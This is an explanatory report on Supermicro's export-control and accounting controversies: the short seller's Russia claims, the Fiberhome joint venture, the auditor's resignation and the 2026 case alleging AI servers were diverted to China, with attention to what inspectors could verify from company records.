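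The short seller wrote that exports to Russia in 2023 were 9.6 times those of 2021, but a footnote in its report puts the 2021 figure at no less than $15.15 million, which makes the ratio at most 8.4. Using 2021 as the baseline also makes the increase look larger. If only about $15 million of the $60.7 million arrived that year, some $45 million arrived in 2020 and the first weeks of 2022. Exports in 2023 were probably closer to three times those of 2020.

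The firm also counted 46 companies in the Russian trade that were under US sanctions or on watchlists by August 2024. Only nine handled Supermicro goods after the United States listed them. A vendor that checked every name against the official lists on the day of sale would not have found the other 37 there.

The figures also don't give a number of machines. Most entries describe the goods only as "server platforms", "motherboards" or something equally vague. Nearly two-thirds of the goods by value fell under a customs code for processing units, which does not separate a server with eight accelerators from one with none. The chips named in the records were generally older Intel and AMD processors. The Russian trade is therefore good evidence that Supermicro products can travel far beyond the first buyer, but not evidence about AI accelerators.

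These weaknesses make the $210 million uncertain, but they do not explain the change in route or why so many new exporters appeared after Supermicro's own shipments stopped.

### Supermicro's reply

Supermicro first said that it "does not comment on rumors and speculation", according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*. In a letter to customers on 3 September 2024, published by Supermicro (2024), Liang wrote that the report contained "false or inaccurate statements" and misleading presentations of public information, and promised to address them "in due course".

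The company responded more fully in December, when it published the board committee's conclusions. The committee had examined 11 export transactions that the auditor had questioned and some of the short seller's export claims. It found no products sold to Russian customers, or that had gone to Russia, in violation of the laws "in place when products were shipped". It also found no sign that anyone at Supermicro knew that products might be diverted.

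Data Center Dynamics set this finding against the $210 million claim. The two may be compatible, though they look contradictory. The committee worked from sales data, emails and documents from 34 people, and earlier reviews by the company's lawyers. If a Turkish trader had bought servers from a distributor and sent them to Moscow, little of this material would have recorded that final shipment. In its published findings, the committee gave no other explanation for the shipments in the customs data and did not say whether it tried to trace any of them.

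The United States tightened its rules in stages after the invasion, so whether a particular shipment broke the law depends on the product and the date. Hindenburg Research described the whole $210 million as apparently violating the bans, but its product descriptions were too vague to establish this.

### The joint venture with Fiberhome

The sales behind the claim about China were in Supermicro's own filings, so the claim needed no customs data. In 2016 Supermicro agreed to form a joint venture with Fiberhome, a Chinese state-controlled telecommunications company. Supermicro holds 30% and Fiberhome 70%. In 2020 the US government put Fiberhome on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and accused it of complicity in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Over the next three financial years Supermicro sold the joint venture $51.2 million, $121 million and $24.2 million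 of components, a total of $196.4 million.

Supermicro believed that it could legally go on supplying the joint venture because the venture was not itself on the list. It told investors that its partner was on the list, but its US filings did not name the partner. Hindenburg Research found the name in the annual report of a Dutch subsidiary, which readers can get only by registering and paying a fee. In 2022 Supermicro's banks amended a credit agreement to stop the company from investing their loans in the venture.

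The short seller also found that the venture had won a contract in November 2021 to supply servers to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions since 2020. It could not find out the contract's value or the type of server, so it could not show that the servers contained Supermicro components.

The committee's published conclusions do not mention the joint venture. In August 2026, after a second internal investigation, Supermicro (2026) reported finding no direct sales of export-controlled products to "known restricted parties". Sales to an unlisted company with a listed majority owner could fall outside that wording. The payments and the ownership are beyond dispute, but the legality of the sales remains open. The filings give only dollar totals, so an inspector could not tell from them whether any of the $196.4 million was for accelerators.

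### Official inquiries and the China route that the report missed

In late 2024, after the short seller's report, the Department of Justice and the SEC subpoenaed Supermicro for documents, according to CFO Dive. The company said it was cooperating. A subpoena does not mean that investigators have found anything. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) lists open inquiries, none of which concerned Russia. The SEC had asked about the customer in the 2026 indictment, among others, a grand jury in New York wanted documents about Liaw and his co-defendants, and the authorities in Taiwan were looking into sales to a technology company.

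Hindenburg Research did not describe accelerator servers going to China through Southeast Asia, the route at the centre of the 2026 case. Its report mentions Malaysia only as the site of a factory campus that Supermicro was building beside Ablecom and Compuware. Yet according to Gerut, prosecutors allege that the scheme was well under way by about May 2024, three months before the report came out.

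The firm's method would probably have missed the alleged shipments of servers to China. Its customs search covered Russia, where importers declared the goods under Supermicro's name. Prosecutors allege that the servers bound for China travelled in unmarked boxes, and a search by brand name would miss them if the paperwork left the name out. None of the former employees the firm quoted described such a route, although prosecutors allege that Liaw was helping to run it while he sat on the board.

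## The auditor's resignation, the late accounts and the review that followed

Ernst & Young (EY), Supermicro's auditor and one of the world's four largest accounting firms, began raising doubts privately about a month before Hindenburg Research published its report. EY resigned in October 2024 with its audit unfinished, and Supermicro filed its accounts for the year to June 2024 six months late. A board committee investigated and found no misconduct. A new auditor, BDO, later judged the company's accounts sound but its controls over financial reporting ineffective.

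Supermicro kept selling servers throughout. Its sales in the three months to September 2024 were $5.9 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Inspectors who relied on audited accounts to corroborate its sales records would have lost that evidence just as the number of machines was growing quickly.

### From EY's first concerns to the overdue accounts

Supermicro hired EY in March 2023 to replace Deloitte and audit its accounts for the year ending in June 2024. According to Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025), EY told the board's audit committee in late July 2024 that it had concerns about governance, transparency and internal control over financial reporting (the company's own checks that its accounts are complete and correct). The board recruited a new director, the lawyer Susie Giordano, to lead a special committee to investigate these concerns.

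Supermicro's annual report was due on 29 August 2024. On 28 August, the day after the short seller's report, the company announced in *Super Micro Computer Inc. to Delay Form 10-K Filing* (2024) that it would miss the deadline because management needed more time to assess internal controls. It said it had not changed its preliminary results, published on 6 August. On 30 August it announced the special committee, saying only that the audit committee had received "information". Investors learned on 30 October that the information had come from the auditor.

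Supermicro disclosed in *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Announces Receipt of Non-Compliance Letter from Nasdaq* (2024) that the exchange had written to it on 17 September about the missing report. Supermicro (2024) later said it had 60 days to file the report or submit a plan for doing so, and that a plan could extend the deadline to 25 February 2025 at the latest, 180 days after the original due date. Nasdaq had suspended the shares over missing accounts in 2018, so investors had reason to take the deadline seriously.

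The special committee gave EY and the board its interim findings on 2 October, according to Supermicro's *Form 10-Q*. EY received more information as the review continued and resigned in a letter dated 24 October. Supermicro disclosed the resignation on 30 October, the last day SEC rules allowed. Its shares fell 33%, ABC News reported.

Supermicro needed a new auditor before it could offer Nasdaq a believable plan. It appointed BDO on 18 November and, according to Fortune (2024), sent the plan to the exchange. On 6 December Nasdaq extended the deadline to 25 February, the latest date its rules allowed. Supermicro filed the annual report and two overdue quarterly reports that day (Supermicro, 2025).

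### What EY wrote in its letter

In a statement quoted in Supermicro's filings, EY said it was resigning because information that had recently come to its attention had left it no longer able "to rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations". EY also said it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management" and could not continue the audit in line with the law or its professional duties.

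Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called the wording of EY's resignation letter "remarkably strong language". Some of that wording comes from SEC rules, which require a company to report certain events when its auditor leaves, including the auditor's inability to rely on management's representations and its unwillingness to be associated with the accounts. EY's letter follows the rule closely and uses both phrases, though an auditor that merely wants to drop a client does not have to use either.

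Supermicro's filings also describe questions EY raised before it resigned, with reference to the COSO framework, a widely used set of principles for internal control. EY asked whether the company showed a commitment to integrity and ethical values, and whether the board and its audit committee were able and willing to oversee the chief executive independently.

EY did not say that any figure in the accounts was false. Supermicro reported no disagreement with EY over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit, apart from the matters in its October filing. It also wrote that the points EY raised did not affect its financial statements.

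EY resigned during its first audit of Supermicro and never issued a report on the company's accounts or controls, so it had not confirmed that the accounts were correct. Supermicro objected to the resignation partly because many of the audit procedures were incomplete. The resignation letter is therefore evidence about the people who prepared the accounts and the directors who oversaw them. The filings quote the letter only in part, and the new information that prompted it remains undisclosed, so outsiders cannot judge how serious that information was.

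### Why an audit needs management's word

An auditor checks a sample of transactions against documents. If a vendor has recorded the sale of 100 servers, the auditor can look at the order, the shipping papers and the payment. Those documents can show that the sale took place, but they would not reveal a private email in which a salesperson promised that the customer could return the servers next quarter.

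Auditors in the United States must obtain a signed statement from management before giving an opinion. In it, managers confirm, among other things, that they have handed over all financial records and disclosed any side agreements, related parties and fraud they know about. An auditor who stops believing these statements cannot solve the problem by testing more invoices, because managers may have kept relevant information out of the files.

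Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty with a state that left a site off its declaration.

### Who investigated, and what they examined

The special committee had one member, Giordano, who hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. Supermicro reported in a December 2024 filing that the lawyers had spent more than 9,000 hours on the review and the accountants more than 2,500, in just over three months. They collected over nine million documents from 89 people, interviewed 68 witnesses and met with both EY and Deloitte.

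The committee's task was narrower than an audit. It had to decide whether EY's information, and other matters that came up, raised "substantial concerns" about the integrity of senior managers and the audit committee, their commitment to accurate accounts, the audit committee's independence, or the company's attitude to rehiring former staff. It concluded that they raised no such concerns on any of these points.

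The committee examined nine people who had resigned after the 2017 accounting investigation and later returned as employees or contractors. It judged the rehiring reasonable, partly because the 2017 investigation had not found that any of them meant to misstate the company's results. But it found lapses in how the company set, tracked and explained limits on their work. It held David Weigand, the chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, primarily responsible for these lapses, though it found no bad faith.

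One of these lapses bears directly on EY's complaint. In June 2024, the last month of the year EY was auditing, Supermicro hired its former chief financial officer as a consultant without telling EY beforehand, an arrangement it has since ended. The description fits Howard Hideshima, who had settled with the SEC in 2020 over the earlier accounts. The committee treated the omission as a failure of process, but an auditor deciding whether to trust managers' statements could reasonably have considered it more serious.

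To check revenue, the team reviewed 52 sales from the fifteen months to June 2024, including two that EY had picked out. It read the orders, shipping documents and payment records, and spoke to the accounting staff. It concentrated on large sums, sales that involved rehired staff, customers who bought heavily at the end of a quarter, and changed delivery dates, because the practices in the SEC's 2020 order would have shown up there. The committee did not disagree with any of the company's decisions about when to record revenue, and found no pattern of shipping incomplete goods at the end of a quarter.

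Supermicro's sales in those fifteen months came to about $17 billion, and the company did not say how much of that the 52 sales covered. Because the team chose sales that looked risky, a clean result is more reassuring than one from 52 random sales, but it does not give an error rate for the unexamined sales.

The committee also found no breach in the company's disclosure of related parties. However, in its annual report for the year to June 2025, Supermicro admitted that its procedures for promptly identifying and disclosing new related-party transactions were inadequate. Both statements can be true if the disclosures were correct despite the poor procedures.

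### The committee's view of exports

The committee reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted, so the auditor's questions in 2024 went beyond the accounts. The committee found no sign that anyone at the company knew of possible diversion and no evidence that anyone had tried to get round export controls. It said the company appeared to have a reasonable compliance programme.

Supermicro published these conclusions on 2 December 2024. Prosecutors allege that the scheme to send servers to China began in October 2023, two months before Liaw, then a senior vice president, rejoined the board. Liaw denies the charges against him. If they are true, the committee cleared the company's export compliance more than a year into the scheme, and it was wrong to say that nobody knew of any diversion, because one of the company's directors did.

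Liaw was almost certainly among the rehired staff the committee considered. The 2025 annual report links his resignation in 2018 to a restructuring of the sales organisation meant to fix weak controls. He returned to full-time work in August 2022. The committee was thus asking whether his return put the accounts at risk at a time when, according to prosecutors, he was helping to break export law.

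A review of 11 transactions could easily have missed such a scheme. Supermicro has not said when the transactions took place or who the customers were, so the sample may not have included any sale to the Southeast Asian company in the indictment. Even if it did, a pass-through company's order, payment and delivery would have looked normal.

Another weakness was the committee's reliance on earlier reviews by the company's lawyers. After the indictment, Liang (2026) wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the alleged schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The compliance staff could have unknowingly passed false information to the lawyers, and the committee's review would then have repeated the mistake.

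### The auditor's doubts against the committee's findings

The committee concluded that the facts it had examined and its interim and final findings did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in EY's letter.

The committee reviewed far more of the company's emails and interviewed far more people than an auditor normally would. EY had worked on the company's books for more than a year and had received the interim findings and further information from the review, but it resigned before the committee reached its final conclusions. Supermicro argued that EY should have waited. It is unclear from the filings whether EY had seen something that the committee judged differently, or had reacted to material that later work cleared up.

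The committee and EY were also answering different questions. The committee asked whether there was evidence of bad faith, so finding none was enough for a favourable answer. EY had to decide whether it could rely on what these managers and directors told it, and an auditor who is unsure has to say no. Both could have read the same emails and reached opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

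Like other US listed companies, Supermicro paid its own auditor, and it also paid for its board's investigations. By resigning, EY gave up the fees from a growing client, which suggests that its doubts were sincere. But EY would also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and Supermicro had already settled with the SEC and been the subject of a short seller's report, so a cautious firm might have resigned on suspicion alone.

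The committee had an incentive not to find misconduct, because Supermicro needed a new auditor and more time from Nasdaq, and such a finding would have made both harder to get. Giordano had joined the board only in August 2024 and had no earlier decisions to defend, but she had to judge the conduct of some of the directors who had appointed her. Her committee did criticise Weigand, by his job title, and called for changes in his department. Outsiders have only the company's summary of her findings.

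BDO accepted the accounts and Supermicro did not have to correct any earlier ones, which supports the committee's view of the figures. EY's doubts about the people at the company look better founded since the indictment, though only a conviction would confirm them, and it would concern exports rather than the accounts.

The board adopted all the committee's recommendations in November 2024 but was slow to carry out some of them. Kenneth Cheung became chief accounting officer at once. The committee had also recommended appointing a new chief financial officer as soon as practicable and a separate chief compliance officer promptly, but Weigand still held both posts in the summer of 2025. On 20 March 2026, the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Supermicro (2026) announced that DeAnna Luna would be acting chief compliance officer and that Liaw had left the board. Weigand was still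 chief financial officer in August 2026, when he took part in Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

### BDO's two opinions

BDO had 99 days between its appointment and the Nasdaq deadline. It gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year to June 2024 but an adverse opinion on internal control, as CFO Dive reported. A clean opinion means the auditor judged that the accounts presented the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The following August, BDO reached the same conclusions about the year to June 2025.

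The opinions are compatible because one concerns the final figures and the other concerns the company's controls for catching errors. When those controls are weak, the auditor has to test more transactions itself. BDO wrote that it took the weaknesses into account when planning its tests for 2025.

BDO arrived more than four months after the year to June 2024 had ended, so it could not have attended a stock count on the last day. Supermicro valued its stock on that date at $4.3 billion. An auditor who arrives late usually counts the stock on a later day and works back through the purchases and sales in between. This method is accepted, but it depends on the company's records of those purchases and sales.

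Supermicro did not restate any earlier accounts, but it did change some preliminary figures from a press release, which does not count as a restatement. In August 2024 it announced a profit of $353 million for the quarter to June, which brought the total for the year to about $1.21 billion. The audited profit for the year was roughly $1.15 billion, according to NBC Connecticut. Supermicro left its reports for the first three quarters unchanged, so the difference of about $55 million must belong to the last quarter, cutting that quarter's profit by about a sixth. Companies often adjust preliminary figures during an audit, so the change is not a sign of fraud.

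The annual report for fiscal 2025 lists four material weaknesses. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts, but it does not mean that such an error has occurred. The table gives one way each weakness could affect the record of a server sale.

| Weakness at 30 June 2025 | Possible effect on a sales record |
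|---|---|
| Poor general controls over some of the IT systems behind the accounts | Someone without permission could alter a stored order or shipment |
| Conflicting duties in the same hands | One employee could both enter a shipment and approve it |
| Poor checks on the completeness and accuracy of information the company produces | A list of a quarter's shipments could leave some out |
| Missing or poorly documented procedures for timely and complete recording, including of new related-party transactions | Staff could record a sale late, or miss that the buyer was a related party |

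Supermicro acknowledged that the weaknesses could have increased the risk of unauthorised access and of manipulation of the data behind its accounts. It reported that during the year it had fixed a fifth problem, in the approval of manual journal entries. These entries are a common way to falsify accounts because staff type them straight into the ledger, whereas an ordinary sale is recorded through an order and a shipment.

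BDO's extra tests are more useful to readers of the accounts than they would be to inspectors. An auditor that distrusts a computer system can check enough invoices to be confident about total revenue. It has little reason to check the accelerators' serial numbers or the end user's name, because an error there would not change revenue. Inspectors would need those entries, which might be in the same poorly controlled systems.

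The company had made progress in repairing its controls by August 2025 but expected the rest of the work to take longer. A year later it still had a material weakness in its IT controls, Scott (2026) reported that September in *Super Micro Computer*. By then it had disclosed weak controls three years in a row.

### What inspectors would have had during the gap

If a chip agreement had been in force in the winter of 2024, Supermicro's most recent audited accounts would have been those for the year to June 2023. They remained the most recent until 25 February 2025, when they were almost 20 months old. The company's sales had more than doubled in the year after those accounts, from $7.1 billion to $15 billion.

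Inspectors could also have read the company's press releases and its unaudited quarterly reports up to March 2024. The press releases were fairly accurate. On 5 November Supermicro estimated sales of $5.9 billion to $6 billion for the quarter to September, a gross margin of about 13.3% and earnings of 68 to 70 cents a share. The report it filed in February gave sales of $5.94 billion, a margin of 13.1% and earnings of 67 cents. That report was also unaudited, although NBC Connecticut described it as audited.

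Small changes in dollars can involve many accelerators. Supermicro's audited sales for the year to June 2024 were about $50 million higher than its preliminary figure. If all of that increase came from AI servers at the prices assumed earlier, $250,000 to $400,000 each, it would represent between 1,000 and 1,600 accelerators. Inspectors could not have told from either set of figures whether all of it came from AI servers.

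When EY resigned, inspectors would have lost an outside check on Supermicro's stock and shipments. A vendor's totals can balance even when its shipment figure is wrong, as in the earlier example of the 800 accelerators, so someone independent has to count the stock. The resignation did not destroy any orders, build records or shipping papers. Nvidia still knew how many accelerators it had delivered, and customs authorities still held the export filings.

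The 31 December cap date in the earlier example would have caused a further problem, because no auditor gave an opinion on how much inventory Supermicro held on that date. BDO audits the company's balance sheet as of 30 June, and the figures Supermicro filed on 25 February 2025 for the end of December 2024 were unaudited. BDO's August 2025 opinion did cover revenue for the whole fiscal year.

Inspectors would also have learned of the auditor's doubts late. EY raised them with the audit committee in late July, and Supermicro made them public three months later. In between, the company disclosed a late report and an investigation, but nothing to indicate that its auditor was losing confidence in its managers.

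### The shareholders' lawsuits

Shareholders who sued over the accounts had less evidence to work with than EY, the committee or BDO. The complaint published by BFA Law alleges that Supermicro misstated its revenue, earnings and margins, and that its internal controls were ineffective. It claims that the company inflated its margins by delivering unfinished or defective products and improperly recording the income. The allegation about controls has the most support because BDO later issued adverse opinions on them, though those opinions concern June 2024 and June 2025. BDO's clean opinions on the accounts count against the claim about revenue.

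In autumn 2026, a California judge dismissed a suit accusing Supermicro of violating its earlier settlement with the SEC, according to Law360. The judge found the complaint too vague, and the dismissal was not final. US law requires shareholders who claim securities fraud to state specific facts, including facts that point to intent, before they can demand a company's internal documents. The judge therefore ruled only on the complaint and had not examined Supermicro's books.

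Other suits were still open when the company filed its annual report in August 2025. Shareholders had sued officers and directors on the company's behalf in five federal cases and three in a California state court. The federal court combined its five cases in January 2025, and the state court combined and paused its three in March. A separate claim in Ontario alleges that the company misrepresented its results and internal controls, and Supermicro has asked the court to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction.

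## The criminal case over servers sent to China

The New York prosecutors who charged Liaw, Chang and Sun in March 2026 say that Supermicro sold servers to a real customer, which paid for them, and that the three men helped this customer send the servers on to China. The prosecutors do not dispute Supermicro's accounts. The description of the route below is based on the indictment and the Justice Department's summaries of it, and remains an allegation except for what Sun has admitted about his own part.

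### The alleged route

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as though the company meant to use them itself.

Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes that hid the contents, and they were then sent to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a licence to send American-made servers to China.

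Every leg of the journey produced paperwork, but Supermicro would normally have kept only some of it. The trip to Taiwan was a transfer between two of its own sites, and the delivery to Company-1 completed a sale. The servers went to China after the sale, so Company-1 and the logistics firm would have kept any papers for that trip.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company is based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. If Company-1 is Thai, the sale probably needed no US licence, because the US began requiring one for such sales to Thailand only in November 2026. No US official would then have had to approve the buyer before the servers left, and Supermicro's compliance staff would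 have been responsible for checking it.

### Real orders and a false end user

Prosecutors treat the records of the purchases as genuine and the records of the end user as false.

| Record | What it showed | Prosecutors' account |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Company-1 was buying servers | Real orders, placed at Liaw's and Chang's direction |
| Payments and revenue | Company-1 paid about $2.5 billion, through banks in New York | Real |
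| Deliveries | The servers reached Company-1 in Southeast Asia | Real |
| End-user documents and messages to Supermicro | Company-1 would run the servers itself | False |
| Leases | Company-1 had enough data-centre space for them | False |

The genuine records are the ones that other people had a reason to check. Supermicro wanted to be paid, and the banks kept their own records of the payments. The false records depended on the word of Company-1 and the people helping it, although a call to the landlord might have exposed a false lease.

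Accurate information about the servers' destinations existed outside Supermicro's files. Prosecutors say that the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them. A treaty inspector limited to company records would not see these messages, though police with a warrant might.

The Justice Department does not say which final recipient the US export filings named. The US government holds those filings, so if they named Company-1, officials could have added up its purchases and seen how fast they were growing. Officials would have learned little from the total if the filings named only Supermicro's site in Taiwan.

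### The sums and the number of accelerators

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts Company-1's purchases at 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, which implies total sales of about $50 billion. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue for the year. At an average of 5%, Company-1 could have stayed below that threshold, unless most of its purchases fell in one financial year.

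Prosecutors also say that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is roughly a third of Supermicro's average sales over three weeks in 2024 and 2025, which were about $1.4 billion. The comparison is loose because Company-1 may have bought some of those servers earlier.

The Justice Department does not explain the burst. Those sending servers through Southeast Asia may have been hurrying to beat a US rule that was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and would have tightened licensing for advanced accelerators in most of the world, including that region. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule that week.

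Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks. Prosecutors clearly believe that far more went there over the whole period, and The Indian Express describes a conspiracy to divert the full $2.5 billion. But the Justice Department does not say in its releases that every server Company-1 bought ended up in China.

The table converts both sums into numbers of accelerators at the server prices assumed earlier. It also includes a price of $500,000 because servers with the newer B200 cost more.

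| Assumed price per server | Accelerators for $510 million | Accelerators for $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | about 16,000 | 80,000 |
| $400,000 | about 10,000 | 50,000 |
| $500,000 | about 8,000 | 40,000 |

Even officials' public statements differ on the number of servers. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the release from the U.S. Department of Justice's Washington headquarters, quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers". The New York prosecutors' release has "significant quantities" in the same quotation. "Hundreds" is probably too low, and the New York wording may be a correction. If fewer than 1,000 servers made up even the $510 million, they would have cost more than $510,000 each on average. According to both releases, the defendants also set out thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the real ones.

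The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If Company-1 made half of its purchases in 2024 and sent all of those on to China, it would account for 20,000 to 40,000 chips, or between a seventh and just under a third of the middle estimate. The true share for 2024 is probably smaller, because prosecutors say the scheme became "more brazen over time". But the servers that allegedly moved in three weeks of 2025 held about as many AI chips as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024.

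### The holds on Company-1's shipments

A compliance hold stops the warehouse from shipping an order until the vendor's compliance staff release it, even if the vendor has already built the server and been paid. A vendor might place a hold when a name resembles one on a government list, when an end-user statement is missing, or when a customer orders more than it seems able to use.

Prosecutors say that Supermicro's compliance team put holds on Company-1's shipments and began audits as the company's purchases grew. The size of the orders gave the team good reason to ask whether Company-1 had anywhere to run the servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. At the prices in the table, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 10,000 servers, which would need 50 to 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, and only a large data centre has that much power.

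According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had capacity for the servers. He also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When someone had to inspect the machines, the defendants allegedly showed them dummy servers. Prosecutors say that Chang and Liaw took steps to remove the holds and undermine the review. haqqin.az's *Контрабанда на миллиарды*, an Azerbaijani news report and a weaker source than the court papers, adds that the defendants pressed compliance staff to speed up shipments.

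If this is right, Supermicro's staff noticed the warning sign and then accepted bad evidence that it was harmless. They had designed their checks mainly to catch customers who lied, and such checks work less well when a board member and the local office manager help the customer answer the questions.

The company's organisation may have made the holds easier to lift. Weigand still held both the finance and compliance posts during the April and May 2025 shipments, so he was responsible for both stopping doubtful sales and the company's financial results. Prosecutors have not accused him of anything, and no public evidence shows that he released a hold on Company-1.

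The number and length of the holds are not public. A log of them would help an inspector if it recorded who asked for each release, who approved it and which documents they relied on. Repeated releases for one fast-growing customer would have drawn attention to Company-1 even if no one knew where the servers had gone.

### Where the defendants and the company stand

Sun first pleaded not guilty, at a hearing on 1 April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*. He changed his plea in October under an agreement with prosecutors. The new plea covers the three charges announced in March, of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and a new charge of conspiring to obstruct justice. The export-control count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

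Prosecutors have not disclosed whether Sun agreed to help them. The judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is now scheduled. Courts often postpone sentencing until a cooperating defendant has testified, so the date would fit a cooperation deal but does not prove there is one. Prosecutors cannot use Sun's plea as evidence that Liaw is guilty. To use his account against Liaw, they would have to call him as a witness, and Liaw's lawyers could then question him about what he received in return for testifying.

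Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. Judge Edgardo Ramos originally set his trial for 2 November 2026, but in June the court moved it to March 2027, as Rubenfeld reported at the time. Press reports still gave the November date as late as October.

Chang was still at large in October. He is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He allegedly did much of the work on the leases and audits, so Liaw's trial may not test all of those allegations.

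Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and they describe its compliance team as one of the targets of the deception. In its first statement, the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it maintained "a robust compliance program". That day it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun, and it later cut its remaining ties with the two employees.

The lack of a charge against Supermicro is less reassuring than an acquittal would be. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors say the defendants aimed "to drive sales and generate revenues", and Supermicro received the money from Company-1. The authorities could still charge the company, or they could decide not to because its staff deceived it. Supermicro's shares lost more than a quarter of their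 value, or about $6 billion, after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*.

### The board's 2026 investigation

By early April 2026 Supermicro's independent directors had opened a formal investigation. Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee, ran it. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The review covered the conduct described in the indictment and also the broader oversight of the company's export-compliance programme.

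Supermicro announced the result of the investigation in August. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, the investigation found that current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that the company dismissed several employees afterwards.

The finding covers only "current" managers, so it excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until March and with whom Supermicro had cut ties before the directors reported. It also covers only what managers knew, so it could be true even if a manager never asked why one customer needed thousands of servers. The company's other August finding, that it had made no direct sales of controlled products to "known restricted parties", is also compatible with the indictment, because the alleged sales to China went through Company-1.

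The directors were also partly reviewing their own board's work, since boards are responsible for overseeing compliance. Another difficulty is that Liu chairs the committee whose statements EY had said it could no longer rely on. The outside lawyers and consultants reduce these problems, but, as in 2024, the company paid them and has not published the evidence.

The directors had a large advantage over the committee that looked at exports in 2024, because they could use the indictment to identify which customer, employees and documents to examine. Their finding is therefore better informed, but it answers a narrower question.

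### Shareholders' claims

Shareholders have questioned the company's account in several suits, but no court has yet tested their claims about China. Soon after the indictment, some accused Supermicro of securities fraud, alleging that it hid how much it depended on illegal sales there. The Wire China's figure suggests that Company-1 brought in about 5% of revenue, a substantial share but far from most of it. To win, the shareholders would also have to show that the company knew about the diversion when it spoke to investors, and the August finding was that its current managers did not know.

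The suit that Law360 reported in October, about two months after the board's August finding, names directors and officers over the alleged diversions. The finding would not necessarily defeat a claim against directors, which can rest on poor supervision as well as on knowledge.

Another shareholder suit, which Morales reported in November, concerns Supermicro's former chief growth officer, who is married to a senior Nvidia executive. The shareholders say there was "no way" she did not know about illegal sales. They appear to infer this from her position, and prosecutors have not charged her. If evidence ever supported the claim, it would also matter to inspectors, who would want to compare Supermicro's records with Nvidia's and would need to know whether the two companies' staff were independent. The marriage alone is not evidence that either company's records are wrong.

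### Similar cases

Supermicro's servers had turned up in China before the indictment. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese tender documents listed restricted Nvidia accelerators inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte. The buyers included universities and research institutes, and the sellers were little-known Chinese firms. ServerNews also cites reports that four universities with ties to the Chinese military had acquired Supermicro AI servers. Tender documents are good evidence that a Chinese institution wanted or bought a particular machine, but poor evidence of how it reached China. Some of the accelerators could have entered the country before the United States restricted them.

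Singapore's best-known case involves two of the same vendors. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. A government minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, which then went on to Malaysia. Because the alleged deception was by customers, better checks by the vendors, such as a call to the supposed data centre, might have uncovered it.

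The US government has since brought cases involving other sellers. Around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that by mid-November the Commerce and Justice departments had counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars in total. The problem is therefore not limited to Supermicro, but these figures do not measure how common it is, because they include only the schemes that investigators found and there is no comparable count of honest sales.

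The same statement describes the US investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Supermicro denies ever supplying. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month US agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges in their statement.

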